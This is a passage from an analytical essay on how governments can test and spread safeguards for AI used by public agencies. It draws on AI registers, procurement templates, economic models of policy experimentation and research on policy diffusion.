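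State governments have been experimenting much as Ball hoped. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reports that Vermont set up a "pilot factory" and wrote a code of ethics that officials expect to keep challenging. In New Jersey, 20% of the state workforce had used the state's AI assistant within a year, and the state used AI to help find more than 100,000 children who were eligible for a summer food benefit. More than a dozen Pennsylvania agencies tested AI on drafting and similar tasks, and employees reported saving time. The states were all cautious about riskier uses, however. New Jersey had not offered the public a chatbot, North Dakota had released nothing to the public, and Vermont's chief information officer advised against AI in critical decisions about people. This caution is sensible, but it means the trials provide little evidence about which safeguards would make such uses acceptable.

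### Two local rules that spread

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their AI systems in September 2020. Each register began with a handful of entries, such as Amsterdam's automated parking checks and Helsinki's chatbots, and described what data each system used, how it worked and what human oversight it had. Seven more cities, including Barcelona and Rotterdam, then worked with them through the Eurocities network on a common register format, which they published in 2023. The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022 with about a hundred entries. By then, algorithms had become a national political issue because of a childcare benefits scandal in which tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

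The cities had written detailed descriptions of a few systems for their residents. The national register collects entries from many public bodies in a standard form that makes them easier to compare, and it covers simpler algorithms as well as AI. It also allowed national politicians to consider making compulsory what had begun as a city's own initiative.

The other case began in San José, California, which founded the GovAI Coalition in 2023 for public agencies that wanted to buy and use AI responsibly. In 2024 the coalition published templates that cities could edit, including a model AI policy, a fact sheet for vendors to complete about their product, and standard contract terms. Several hundred agencies had joined within two years, though some members may not use the templates and some non-members may. The templates also gave agencies some of the buying power that supporters of central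 rules attribute to central coordination, because a vendor can more easily ignore a question from one small city than the same question from hundreds of customers.

No published evaluation appears to have shown that either rule worked before other governments copied it. Evaluators could have asked whether residents read the register entries, or whether writing them led officials to discover faults, but with only two cities and a handful of entries in each, they could hardly have answered either question by 2022. The two registers were also not independent trials, because the same Finnish company, Saidot, had built both. Evaluators could test the templates by comparing vendors' answers and contract terms in cities that used them with those in similar cities that did not. Other governments seem to have copied the registers and templates because they were sensible, available and easy to adopt.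 Those are reasonable grounds for copying them, but weak evidence that they protect anyone.

Both rules also needed organisations that could spread them. Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, argue that scholars have failed to explain how US states overcome scarce resources, misaligned incentives and the temptation to free-ride on others' experiments. Their own explanation is that networks of interest groups, activists and funders often drive policy innovation. The GovAI Coalition and Eurocities are networks of governments, but they did similar work. If an agency outside any such network invents a good safeguard, it may well not spread to other agencies.

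Rules that inform governments may also spread more easily than rules that give people rights. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and examined 49 AI governance documents from 19 states. In North Carolina, duties that make the state's AI systems visible to officials were in force, but the AI-specific provisions for challenging and correcting a decision were still advisory. People had no right to insist on being notified, even though agencies had a duty to notify them. Gaikwad and colleagues attribute part of the gap to divided authority and limited capacity, which would also be problems for an agency that wrote its rules alone.

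### Variation without controls

Wiseman and Owen (2018) object in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* that much of what state and local governments do differently is not an experiment, even on a generous definition. Their definition requires a hypothesis, policies that differ, control of other possible causes, data, a written record, and repetition with adjustments. The table applies this definition to agencies that write their own rules and to a single agency that runs a trial in its own offices.

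| What an experiment needs | Forty agencies each write their own rule | One agency assigns two safeguards at random to its 40 offices |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Often unstated | "Written reasons will reduce wrongly stopped payments" |
| Policies that differ | Yes, but in several ways at once and from different dates | One difference, from the same date |
| Control of other causes | Little, since work, staff and claimants all differ | Random assignment balances the offices on average |
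| Data | Each agency counts errors its own way, if at all | One definition for every office |
| Written record | Optional | Optional, unless someone requires it |
| Repetition | Only if others copy the rule and measure again | The agency can test a third safeguard next year |

Agencies that write their own rules may not learn which ones work. Wiseman and Owen compare American states and localities to a laboratory with fifty research animals, no two alike. If a hospital that requires a second reader for its AI makes fewer errors than a benefits agency that requires written reasons, the safeguard may not be the cause. Governments may also abandon a policy as soon as a neighbour's looks better, before anyone has enough data to know whether it is. Officials have little reason to collect the data, because they adopted the policy believing in it and measurement takes money away from the service.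 An analyst at the Environmental Protection Agency once asked how it could help a career to show that the agency had made a wrong prediction three years earlier.

One reply, from Landau's paper, is that a single rule imposed on everyone by the centre is also an experiment, but one with no comparison group. Forty different rules make a poor comparison, but researchers can sometimes use statistics to adjust for the differences between agencies. If one rule is introduced everywhere on the same day, they can only compare before with after, and AI systems change so quickly that the tool may be different by then. Wiseman and Owen accept that policy experiments fall along a continuum, and that "tin-standard" ones are sometimes the best a government can hope for.

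Wiseman and Owen argue that the federal government can experiment as well as the states can, but their main example also supports agency-level experimentation, because the experimenters worked for an agency, the US Department of Agriculture. After dust storms stripped farms of topsoil, the department sent staff to rural research stations to test ways of conserving soil and of persuading farmers to adopt them. Over nearly a century, the work developed into a joint programme with states and localities and has produced hundreds of scientific papers. The department could do this because it controlled its own stations. Similarly, a benefits agency can assign safeguards at random to its own offices without another agency's consent, whereas a state cannot assign policies at random to other states.

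The objection shows that variation alone doesn't produce knowledge, but agencies with enough offices and skill can still run proper trials. A small agency with one office and two risky systems has neither. Even a large agency learns mainly about its own work, and it has little reason to publish embarrassing results or to measure things in a way other agencies can use. An agency that is free to write its own rule also doesn't have to test it. It could choose the lightest safeguards it can defend, and its managers would never have to find out what problems a stricter rule would have caught.

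## The case for local trials first and common rules later

Under a third position, agencies first try different safeguards for a similar problem, and the centre later turns what worked into a rule for all of them. The "policy laboratory" that Kollman and colleagues simulated works in this order, but their simulated governments were programmed to always search for better policies, while real agencies can choose not to. Economists have studied that choice since 1980, mostly for states and provinces. They usually find that separate governments run too few trials, but they disagree about whether a centre would do better.

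### Waiting for someone else to go first

Free-riding means waiting for others to run a trial and then using their results. Suppose a benefits agency wants to know whether officers catch more of a fraud score's errors when they must write down a reason before stopping a payment. The test takes staff time, slows some payments and may embarrass the agency. If the tax office is planning the same test, the benefits agency can skip its own and use the tax office's results. But the tax office can reason the same way, and then neither runs the test.

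Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, applied this reasoning to politicians who want to be re-elected. She found that uncoordinated governments wait for each other's results, and that those that do experiment may duplicate each other's work. A politician whose experiment fails looks worse than a neighbour who did nothing, and if the experiment succeeds, the neighbour can soon copy it. Agency heads don't face voters, but an auditor is more likely to criticise a manager whose trial went wrong than one who never ran a trial.

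### When one agency's result is news for another

Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, asked how free-riding depends on the similarity of the governments. In the model, two governments each choose between an old policy and a new one, in two successive periods. The old policy has a known payoff of zero. The payoff of the new policy in place i and period t is

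π(i,t) = θ(i) + ε(i,t)

where θ is the policy's lasting value in that place and ε is passing luck, such as an unusually quiet year. Governments see only the sum, so one good result does not prove that the policy is good. The lasting values in the two places are correlated. With a correlation near 1, a policy that works in one place will almost certainly work in the other, and with a correlation near 0, a result in one place is no guide to the other.

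In Strumpf's model, trying a new policy can make sense even when officials expect it to be slightly worse than the old one, because the government can keep it in the second period if it does well and drop it if it does badly. A local government deciding on its own considers only what it will learn for itself, while a central government considers the benefit to both places. Strumpf assumes, however, that the central government must use the same policy in both.

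One of Strumpf's illustrations uses an expected payoff of −0.125, a standard deviation of 1 for the lasting value, and a second period that counts for three-quarters as much as the first. With those values, the model's formulas give these results:

| Correlation between places | Two separate governments | One centre, one policy for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Both try, gaining 0.04 each | No trial, because trying would lose 0.01 in total |
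| 0.9 | One tries and gains 0.04; the other waits and gains 0.15 | Trial in both places, gaining 0.13 in total |

When places differ, free-riding hardly matters because a neighbour's result is of little use. The centre does badly in that case because it has to keep or drop the policy everywhere at once. When places are alike, separate governments are more tempted to wait for each other's results. Strumpf proves that the centre runs more trials than they do whenever the correlation between places is above some positive threshold.

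More trials do not always bring more benefit, however. At a correlation of 0.9, the separate governments gain 0.19 in total and the centre only 0.13, because a second trial adds little information about a policy that works almost identically in both places. But the separate governments gain this much only if one of them agrees to go first. Strumpf concentrates on the case where each government leaves the decision partly to chance. Each then tries the policy with a probability of about 35%, neither tries it about 42% of the time, and the total gain falls to 0.10.

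Two changes to the model matter for a government with many agencies. The first is adding more governments, which lowers the threshold and widens the centre's lead in trials. Each government has more neighbours to wait for, and a centre that tries a policy in forty places can separate luck from lasting value much better than one that tries it in two. The second is allowing several promising new policies. The centre can still use only one at a time, while two separate governments each learn more when they try different policies. Free-riding then encourages variety, and the separate governments may learn more than the centre even if they are very alike.

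Safeguards for AI fit the second change well because there are many to try. Officers could write down their reasons, consult a second reader, or form their own view before they see the score. The correlation between agencies' results probably varies with the question. Agencies that have bought the same model share its faults, so each has a reason to wait for another to test it, and a centre could usefully organise the testing. But a safeguard that makes benefits officers question a score may not work on border guards, and on questions like that, the others lose little if each agency runs its own trials.

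The results that favour separate governments depend heavily on the assumption that a central government must treat every place alike. Strumpf defends this assumption by arguing that constitutions protect local powers, regions resist being given the less promising policy, and a central government struggles to monitor many policies at once. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, call the assumption unrealistic. They cite a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 pilot schemes by the UK government in five years. China's central government has also long tested policies in selected places. The constitutional argument does not apply to agencies that share a chief executive, but monitoring many policies is still difficult, especially if agencies define errors differently.

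### Trials that suit nobody else

Governments also choose what to try, and Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, show that this choice can go wrong too. Each of their two districts, which could equally be agencies, receives

I − c(y − t) − Jk

Here, I is 1 if the policy the agency ends up using has proved successful, and 0 otherwise. The agency's ideal policy is t, and the one it ends up using is y. The agency's loss from the distance between them is c, which grows faster as the distance increases. J is 1 if the agency ran a trial and 0 if it did not, and k is the cost of a trial. A trial succeeds with probability p. Each agency chooses a policy to develop, then decides whether to run a trial of it. Both agencies then see both results, and each picks one of the two policies.

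In this example, two agencies are identical, so distance causes no loss, and p = 0.5 and k = 0.3. An agency on its own would run the trial, because its expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.3. The table shows what happens when there are two.

| Trials | Agency A | Agency B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A tries | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Both try | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

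If A runs a trial, a trial by B helps B only when A's fails and B's succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time. B's trial would cost it 0.3 for an expected gain of 0.25, so B waits. But A would also benefit if its own trial failed and B's succeeded, so B's trial is worth 0.5 to the two agencies together and would raise their combined net gain from 0.70 to 0.90.

This model assumes that both agencies decide at the same time. If B could instead wait for A's result and run its own trial only when A's failed, the total would be 1.05, because the agencies would skip the second trial whenever the first succeeded. Taking turns is cheaper but slower, and a faulty fraud score would go on stopping honest people's payments in the meantime. Each agency would also rather go second, with an expected payoff of 0.60, than first, with 0.45.

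Agencies that differ a little behave more strangely. Suppose each agency has an ideal level of strictness for human review, measured in steps, and loses as much from a rule ten steps from that ideal as it gains from a working safeguard. The loss grows with the square of the distance, and p and k are the same as before.

| Steps between the agencies' ideals | Steps between the trials that would serve both best | Steps between the trials they choose |
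|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Only one agency runs a trial |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |

Both agencies would do best to test policies between their ideals, so that if one trial failed, that agency could adopt the other's policy with little loss. Left to themselves, they don't do this. When their ideals are six steps apart, neither much likes the other's rule, so each tests its own ideal. When their ideals are only three steps apart, each would be tempted to wait for the other's trial. Each agency prevents this by testing something the other would dislike, even though that means a worse policy for itself. The more alike the agencies are, the further apart their trials become, until one of them gives up and lets the other wait. Callander and Harstad conclude that some difference between governments can be better than none. With these numbers, agencies about 4.5 steps apart would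 gain a combined 0.80, compared with 0.70 for identical ones.

An agency seems unlikely to spoil its own trial deliberately to put pressure on another. In an interview with Andrews (2015) for Stanford's business school, Callander described a milder problem, in which a state picks the policy that suits it exactly, even when another would be acceptable to both it and its neighbour. Agencies can easily do this without acting strategically. A benefits agency that builds its trial around its own case-management software and its own definition of an error will produce results that the tax office can't use.

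### A contest for the common rule

Callander and Harstad then add what they call a "clumsy" central government. It makes everyone use one of the policies once the trial results are known, but it cannot order trials or choose what agencies test. If only one trial succeeded, it picks that policy. If both succeeded or both failed, it picks the one closer to the wishes of the median voter, the person in the middle of the range of opinion, whose position nobody knows until then. Within one government, a minister or budget office would make the choice.

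Agencies now have a new reason to run a trial, which is to avoid having to live under someone else's rule. Call the extra cost of living under the other agency's rule D. When both agencies test equally moderate policies, the expected benefit of a trial to an agency whose neighbour is also running one is:

- with local choice, p(1 − p) + p²D;
- with a common rule to follow, p(1 − p) + ½pD.

The first term, the chance that the agency succeeds where the neighbour fails, is the same in both. The second term differs. With local choice, an agency would adopt its neighbour's rule only if the neighbour had succeeded, so its own success saves it D only in that case. With a common rule, its own success improves its chances whether the neighbour succeeds or fails, but only by half. The contest therefore encourages trials when ½p is greater than p², that is, when a trial is more likely to fail than to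 succeed.

At p = 0.5, as in the earlier example, the two benefits are equal, so a common rule has drawbacks and doesn't encourage any trials. The paper gives another example, with p = ⅓ and k = ¼, in which the common rule is better if the agencies' ideals are less than 3.5 steps apart and both run trials. If their ideals are three steps apart, the contest reduces the distance between their trials from 8.3 steps to 5.6 and raises each agency's expected gain from 0.18 to 0.21. At four steps, local choice is better, at 0.24 against 0.22. The contest therefore helps only in a limited range, and only slightly.

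The drawback of imposing one rule comes after the trials. With p = ⅓, the two trials have the same result five times out of nine, and the centre then makes one agency change its rule for no gain in quality. In four of those five cases both trials have failed, so one agency has to replace its failed safeguard with the other agency's, which also failed. Even when the chosen safeguard works, it may not suit the agency that has to adopt it. A benefits agency that handles thousands of claims a day might have to adopt a hospital's rule that a second expert reads every case. Callander and Harstad accept that imposing one rule after the trials is always inefficient, and defend it only for what it makes agencies do beforehand.

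Agencies may not trust a promise of a common rule, because once the trials are over, a sensible centre would want to let unlike agencies keep different rules. If agencies expect that, they have no reason to compete to have their own rule adopted by all. Callander told Andrews that competing states need to agree in advance to adopt whichever policy does best, and gave the Affordable Care Act, which drew on a Massachusetts health reform, as an example of a state policy that became national. But the states had made no such agreement, so the example is little evidence that the prospect of a common rule encouraged anyone to experiment.

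The contest also gives agencies a reason to exaggerate their results, since the winner keeps its own rule. In Callander and Harstad's model, everyone can see whether a trial succeeded, and they mention the difficulty of verifying results only in passing. Verification would be a serious problem for AI safeguards, where an agency can make a trial look better by leaving out wrongly stopped payments that nobody appealed. A centre choosing a common rule this way would need evaluators from outside the competing agencies.

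The number of agencies matters here too, but in the opposite direction from Strumpf's model. Callander and Harstad find that local choice is always better than an imposed common rule once the number of agencies reaches 1/p, where p is each trial's chance of success. If that chance is 10%, the threshold is ten agencies. With many competitors, somebody else will probably succeed, and the centre will probably choose another agency's rule even if an agency's own trial succeeds. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Strumpf's centre runs trials itself, while Callander and Harstad's only chooses among finished ones. Together they suggest that a government with forty agencies should organise trials instead of holding a contest.

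Paying agencies for useful trials may be better than either. In the case of the two identical agencies, suppose an agency that adopts the other's successful safeguard pays it 0.1, a tenth of the safeguard's value. Waiting is then worth 0.45 to B instead of 0.50. Running its own trial is also worth 0.45, so a slightly larger payment would lead B to run one. Callander and Harstad show that, with the right payment, local choice produces the best possible outcome and always beats an imposed common rule, because no agency has to accept a rule that suits it badly. A central fund that paid agencies whose safeguards others adopted would have much the same effect.

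In the model, openness can also discourage trials, because agencies that can copy each other's successes perfectly are more tempted to wait. Callander and Harstad find that slightly imperfect copying can leave both agencies better off. This is a weak argument for secrecy about AI, because a hidden result may be a fault that is harming people in another agency, and payments can encourage trials without hiding results.

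Some parts of a rule are worth making common because uniformity itself has value. The model includes a benefit when both agencies use the same policy, for example because each can then use the other's later improvements, and if this benefit is large enough, the common rule is better. A common rule is probably better for definitions of error rates and the questions on a vendor's form, but probably not for the amount of human review before an agency stops a payment.

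Finally, a common rule tends to end the trials that produced it. Callander and Harstad suggest that this is fine in a stable world, but that a centre facing new uncertainty will return the issue to local governments so that trials can restart. They give US welfare policy in the 1990s as an example. This is a conjecture, not a result of their model, but it matters here because a vendor can replace an AI model within months of the trial that justified the rule. The centre could set a date for reopening a common rule, or leave a few agencies free to keep testing alternatives.

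### Who bears the risk

Cai and Treisman drop the assumption that the centre must impose one policy, and look instead at elections. Their main model has three districts. Under local control, a candidate has to please the voters of one district. A candidate for central office needs only two of the three districts, and can promise them the benefits of a risky trial in the third.

Suppose a successful policy gives a district a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and a failure gives it a loss of 2. A policy that has worked in one district delivers 80% of its value elsewhere. If a trial has a 45% chance of success, the best plan for the country is to run trials in two districts. Local governments run none, because each counts only its own gain, while competition between central candidates leads to two on average. If the chance falls to 30%, the best plan is to run no trials. Local governments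 again run none, but central candidates still run one on average, because they can give up on the district that bears the risk. In nearly every version of the model, the centre runs at least as many trials as local governments do. It often runs too many for the country as a whole, while local governments run too few.

The model is about voters in districts and does not transfer directly to agencies, but a government could face a similar temptation. It could test an aggressive fraud score on people who claim a small benefit, knowing that few voters claim it, while everyone else benefits from the savings. A central programme of AI trials would therefore need to protect the people in them, for example by letting them opt out, as US agencies must do in exempt pilots where possible.

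Cai and Treisman's result depends on whose votes the politicians want. Kotsogiannis and Schwager (2005), in *On the Incentives to Experiment in Federations*, model governors who hope to become president. Voters cannot see how able a governor is, so the able ones each try a different new policy to prove it, while the less able keep the old policy. A federation can then experiment more than a country with a single government. Kotsogiannis and Schwager set out to show that this is possible, and picked an equilibrium in which it happens. Strumpf explains why it might not. Competition encourages trials if voters reward the governor with the most successful new policy, but the old policy is the safe choice if they reward whoever has the best results this year.

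Data on US welfare reforms from 1978 to 2007 give some support to the more cautious view. According to *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking re-election, and governors with little support experimented more than those with strong support. Governors apparently took more risks when they had less to lose. If the same is true of agency heads, a government that judges them on this year's error rates should expect few trials of new safeguards, even if its rules allow them.

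### Common goals and local methods

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, who studied how the European Union makes rules for very different countries, describe an arrangement without a winner, which they call experimentalist governance. It has four steps, which repeat:

1. The centre and the local bodies agree on broad goals and on ways to measure progress.
2. Local bodies choose their own methods of reaching the goals.
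3. In return, they report their results regularly and explain them to their peers, who compare the methods.
4. The centre and the local bodies revise the goals, measures and procedures in light of what they have learned.

One of Sabel and Zeitlin's examples is EU water policy, which set a common goal of good water quality and left countries to draw up plans for their own river basins. Agencies that use fraud scores might similarly agree to halve the number of wrongly stopped payments and count them the same way. One agency could require written reasons for stopping a payment, and another could require a second reader. Both would have to explain poor results to officials who do similar work. After a year, they might discover that delaying a payment for weeks causes as much hardship as stopping it altogether, and change the measure.

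Under this arrangement, unlike in a contest, an agency whose method works can keep it even if another method works slightly better elsewhere, so it does not have to adopt a rule that fits it badly. The goals can also change, whereas in Callander and Harstad's model everyone knows from the start what success means. That makes the arrangement better suited to a technology whose harms are still being discovered. It does less than a contest to prevent free-riding, though. An agency that has tried nothing has to admit it to its peers, but it could satisfy them with a trial too small to reveal anything.

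Sabel and Zeitlin argue that the arrangement suits cases where nobody is sure of the right solution and no single participant can impose one. AI in government meets the first condition. The second fits the European Union better than agencies under one president, who can end the discussion at any time by ordering a common rule. That power might help if agencies knew that the centre would use it only against those that refused to report. Sabel and Zeitlin call this kind of threat a penalty default, a rule so unattractive that everyone prefers to cooperate. For a fraud score, the default could require an agency to switch the score off until the agency reports.

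A related proposal concerns AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps and use other software to do it. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on a review of earlier research and interviews with six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. In most of these organisations, separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity approved projects at fixed points, for instance when a team began to process a new kind of data, and paid little attention after launch. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

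Schmitz and colleagues argue that oversight by a separate unit will not work for AI agents, because they take too many actions for the unit to review each one and often cross departmental boundaries. They propose oversight that is "centrally coordinated, but diffused". The staff whose work the agent does would monitor it day to day, while specialists would test it before launch and audit it occasionally. Some central oversight would still be needed, partly because the staff who supervise an agent may come to rely on its judgement.

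The centre in this proposal is a unit within one organisation, so the study offers only an analogy for a whole government, not direct evidence. It also covers only six officials, all of whom had taken an AI course that the first author coordinated. Their experience still supports one part of Sabel and Zeitlin's approach. Officials reported more success where compliance experts sat on the project team, or where AI specialists from different units met informally, than where a separate unit judged the project. Some officials who faced a separate unit had cut back their projects before submitting them. Agencies could do the same before reporting to a central body, which would then base its common rules only on the trials that officials had thought safe to report.

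## Whether governments learn from each other's results

Agency trials help other agencies only if officials elsewhere look at the results and act on them. The models of local trials largely assume that they do. Researchers have tested this assumption on US states, rich countries, and cities in the United States, Brazil and China. Policies clearly spread between governments, but there is much less evidence that they spread because they worked.

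### Four ways a policy can spread

Researchers usually explain the spread of a policy by learning, competition, imitation or coercion. The table applies these four mechanisms to a benefits agency that makes officers write down a reason before they stop a payment because of a fraud score. A tax office made the same rule a year earlier.

| Mechanism | Why the benefits agency adopts the rule | What would make it drop the rule |
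|---|---|---|
| Learning | The tax office's records show fewer wrongly stopped payments | Evidence that the rule doesn't work |
| Competition | Agencies with careful rules are winning more of the AI budget | The advantage disappears |
| Imitation | A respected agency has the rule, and having one looks responsible | Respected agencies give it up |
| Coercion | The budget office orders it, or ties funding to it | The order or the condition ends |

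The benefits agency ends up with the same rule in every row. If the safeguard later turns out not to work, an agency that adopted the rule because of evidence has a reason to drop it, while one that was copying or obeying may keep it for years.

According to *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*, a conference paper on how policy ideas spread between US states, Elkins and Simmons group coercion with cooperation as a form of coordinated action, separate from diffusion. But coercion is hard to leave out of an account of how policies spread inside one government, where the centre can give orders.

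Officials can also learn that a policy is better and still not adopt it. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking ‘Galton’s Problem’ Seriously*, proposed a theory in which a government changes policy when

E(new)U(new) − E(old)U(old) > C/p

E is how well a policy solves the problem, and it is the only one of the four terms that learning affects. U is what officials gain from the policy in votes and in satisfying their own convictions, C is the cost of changing policy, and p is the chance that an attempt to change succeeds.

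Suppose the benefits agency's current safeguard catches half of the fraud score's errors, U is 1 for both safeguards, C is 0.2 and p is 0.8. Officials will then switch to the tax office's safeguard only if it catches more than 75% of errors, so they will keep their own even if they know the other catches 70%. But if they like the tax office's safeguard for other reasons, and U is 2 for it, they will switch even if it catches only 40%. A researcher who looks only at what agencies adopt would miss the learning in the first case, and might take the switch to a worse safeguard in the second as evidence of learning.

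### How researchers trace a policy

Most diffusion studies use event history analysis, which estimates how likely each government without a policy is to adopt it in a given year. The estimate depends on the government's own features, such as income or the party in power, and on which other governments have already adopted the policy.

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, show how such a study can measure the influence of earlier adopters. For each of the 48 contiguous states, they identify the 15 nearest states, about a third of the others. If 16 of the other 47 states have a law and five of them are among the nearest 15, that is about what chance would produce, and the measure is close to 0. If ten of the 16 are among the nearest 15, it is close to 1. The measure works the same way for states with similar populations, similar voters or the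 same party in power, so the researchers can compare how well each kind of similarity predicts adoption.

Other studies look at pairs of governments. Each government is paired with every other twice, once as the possible follower and once as the possible leader, so 18 countries make 306 ordered pairs. For each pair and year, the researcher records whether the follower did what the leader had already done. This design is useful for studying learning because the analysis can include the leader's results.

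Comparing pairs of governments has weaknesses too. Including pairs in which the leader has not acted adds cases where copying was impossible. The pairs also overlap. France, for example, appears with both Germany and Italy, and a method that treats these pairs as independent will overstate the amount of evidence. Most importantly, a follower that does the same thing as a leader may have had its own reasons.

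### Governments that only seem to follow

Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) made a more general case for this last weakness in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*. They compared a version of their model in which governments learn from each other's experiments with one in which governments learn only from their own. The results were similar enough that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

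Agencies can appear to learn from each other even when each uses only its own results. In a hypothetical example, forty agencies each test written reasons as a safeguard in their own offices, and none looks at another's results. The safeguard works in 80% of the twelve agencies that pay out or collect money, and in 20% of the other 28. After a few years, about ten of the twelve have kept it, compared with about six of the other 28. A researcher who knew only the adoption dates would see that agencies tend to adopt the safeguard when similar agencies already have it, and could easily conclude that they learned from each other.

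*Simulating policy diffusion through learning* (Adam, 2016) uses a computer simulation of 49 states on a seven-by-seven grid, all starting with the less effective of two policies. In one version, each state considers only its own experience, and in the other it relies mainly on its neighbours'. Adam concludes that clusters of adopting states can mislead researchers into seeing diffusion where there is none, and considers reversals a better sign. A government that drops a policy it introduced itself, with no change of party, may have seen how the policy did elsewhere. Bavaria's conservative government, for example, introduced university tuition fees and later abolished them.

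Adam's rule for states that learn from others gives extra weight to neighbours' results. This magnifies the swings in those states' opinions and may cause some of the reversals. The proposal is still useful, because many studies stop tracking a government once it adopts a policy. DellaVigna and Kim's main source, for example, does not record whether a state later repealed a law.

### Studies that include the results

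A stronger test is whether governments copy successes more than failures. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden, 2006) applied this test to the Children's Health Insurance Program, a US federal scheme whose details each state decides. The study paired states from 1998 to 2001 and checked whether one state's programme became more like the other's. It counted a programme as successful if it reduced the share of poor children without insurance. States were more likely to imitate those with successful policies than those with failing ones, and they followed states with similar politics, populations and budgets, not simply their neighbours.

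Success had more influence on changes that made the programme cheaper than on changes that made it more expensive, which matters for AI rules because most safeguards for AI cost money. Success also had more influence on changes made by legislatures than on those made by administrative agencies, so it would be risky to assume that agencies are better at learning from each other than the states' elected politicians are.

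In *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?* (2010), Gilardi studied cuts in unemployment benefits in 18 rich countries to find out whether all governments learn from the same results. For each country that had made a cut, he recorded how unemployment changed over the electoral term and how the governing party did at the next election. On average, neither result made other governments more likely to cut benefits.

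The effects appeared when Gilardi separated governments by party. Governments made up only of left parties were about 7 percentage points more likely to copy another country's benefit cut if unemployment there had fallen instead of risen. Right-wing governments did not respond to unemployment, apparently because they were willing to cut benefits regardless. Governments made up only of right parties were about 4 points more likely to copy a cut if the party that made it had gained votes.

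Gilardi explains this by officials' prior beliefs. Three ministers who read the same evidence that a tax cut raised revenue may reach different conclusions, even if all three reason perfectly, because one was already sure that it would, one was sure that it would not, and one had no firm opinion. An average over all governments may therefore hide learning by some of them.

The unemployment rate is also a poor measure of what a benefit cut achieved, because it rises and falls for many other reasons. Governments may have reacted to a fall in unemployment abroad that the cut didn't cause. Officials could make the same mistake with AI, for instance by copying the safeguards of an agency whose fraud score looks accurate because its claims are simple. If agency heads are like Gilardi's right-wing governments, some will pay more attention to whether another agency's AI project pleased ministers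 than to whether it harmed claimants.

Governments also need to notice failures. In *Failures*, Volden (2016) studied US states that had welfare-to-work policies between 1997 and 2002. When two states had the same policy, one was much more likely to abandon it if it had failed in the other, meaning that it had not moved people into jobs, reduced the number on welfare or lowered poverty.

Here too, how much a state learned depended on its politics and its legislature. According to UVA Batten's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, a summary from the university where Volden works, states learned far less from each other when they were more than 70 points apart on an ideology scale. Conservative states did not abandon policies at a significant rate after those policies failed in liberal states. Legislatures whose members earned almost $100,000 a year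 learned more than those whose members earned less than $10,000. Full-time legislators have more time and staff to find out what happened elsewhere, and the same is probably true of an agency with a full-time AI team.

*Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, by Volden, Butler and colleagues, supports the findings about ideology with an experiment. Local officials in the United States read short descriptions of other cities' policies and could ask to learn more. Officials who disliked a kind of policy were less interested, but became more willing to learn about it when the description stressed that it had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it. Officials who liked the kind of policy were less willing to learn from places run by the other party. Because the researchers controlled what each official read, the objection about governments acting alone does not apply. However,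 asking to learn more is a much smaller step than changing a rule.

In both the insurance and welfare studies, the federal government had created the programme and states chose how to run it. The states had similar goals, and an outsider could compare the share of children with insurance or the number of people in work. This resembles the arrangement of common goals and local methods that Sabel and Zeitlin describe. The federal framework gave states results they could compare, but two studies cannot show that it caused the learning.

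### When party matters more than results

Volden's studies each cover a few years of one programme. DellaVigna and Kim studied 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020 in areas such as education, health, crime and taxes. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was whether nearby states had it. Since 2000, it has been whether states controlled by the same party have it.

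In the 2010s, a typical state had about a 5% chance of adopting a given law in a given year. DellaVigna and Kim estimate that this chance would be about 7% if the law was clearly popular among nearby states. It would be about 9% if one party controlled the state's governorship and both houses, and the law was clearly popular among other states under the same party. In earlier decades, party control had no consistent effect.

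Voters may simply have sorted themselves, so that those in states run by the same party now want the same policies. DellaVigna and Kim tested this by adding surveys of voters' policy opinions and data on migration, which may spread information between states. Including these reduced the estimated effect of geography and population by over a third, but hardly changed that of party control. DellaVigna and Kim also found that after 1990, a state that moved from divided to single-party government became about 2 percentage points more likely each year to pass a law that suited the new governing party, but no more likely to pass a neutral one. They found no such effect before 1990.

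The expansion of Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, shows that party politics can outweigh need. The federal government offered to pay the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% later. States that voted more Republican joined later or not at all, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit. Voting did not predict how soon states joined the original Medicaid programme, which began in 1966.

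DellaVigna and Kim do not know how well most of the laws worked, so they cannot say in general whether good laws spread faster. They could check only a smaller group that economists had evaluated. In that group, party similarity now helps predict which states adopt a law, whether or not the law worked. Apart from the study of single-party government, they describe their findings as patterns, not causes.

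Unlike states, agencies share a chief executive, so one agency has no partisan reason to ignore another's results. But a new government can replace the common rules for all of them at once, as in the United States in 2025, and then the old safeguards remain for comparison only in agencies that choose to keep them.

### Why cities ignored their own trials

Governments may find it hard to locate or apply each other's results. A city that runs a randomised trial in its own offices has neither problem, so its response to the results tests whether evidence alone is enough. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 such trials, which 30 US cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019. The team helps governments test small changes in how they communicate. A typical trial compared a city's usual letter about an unpaid bill with a simpler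 one.

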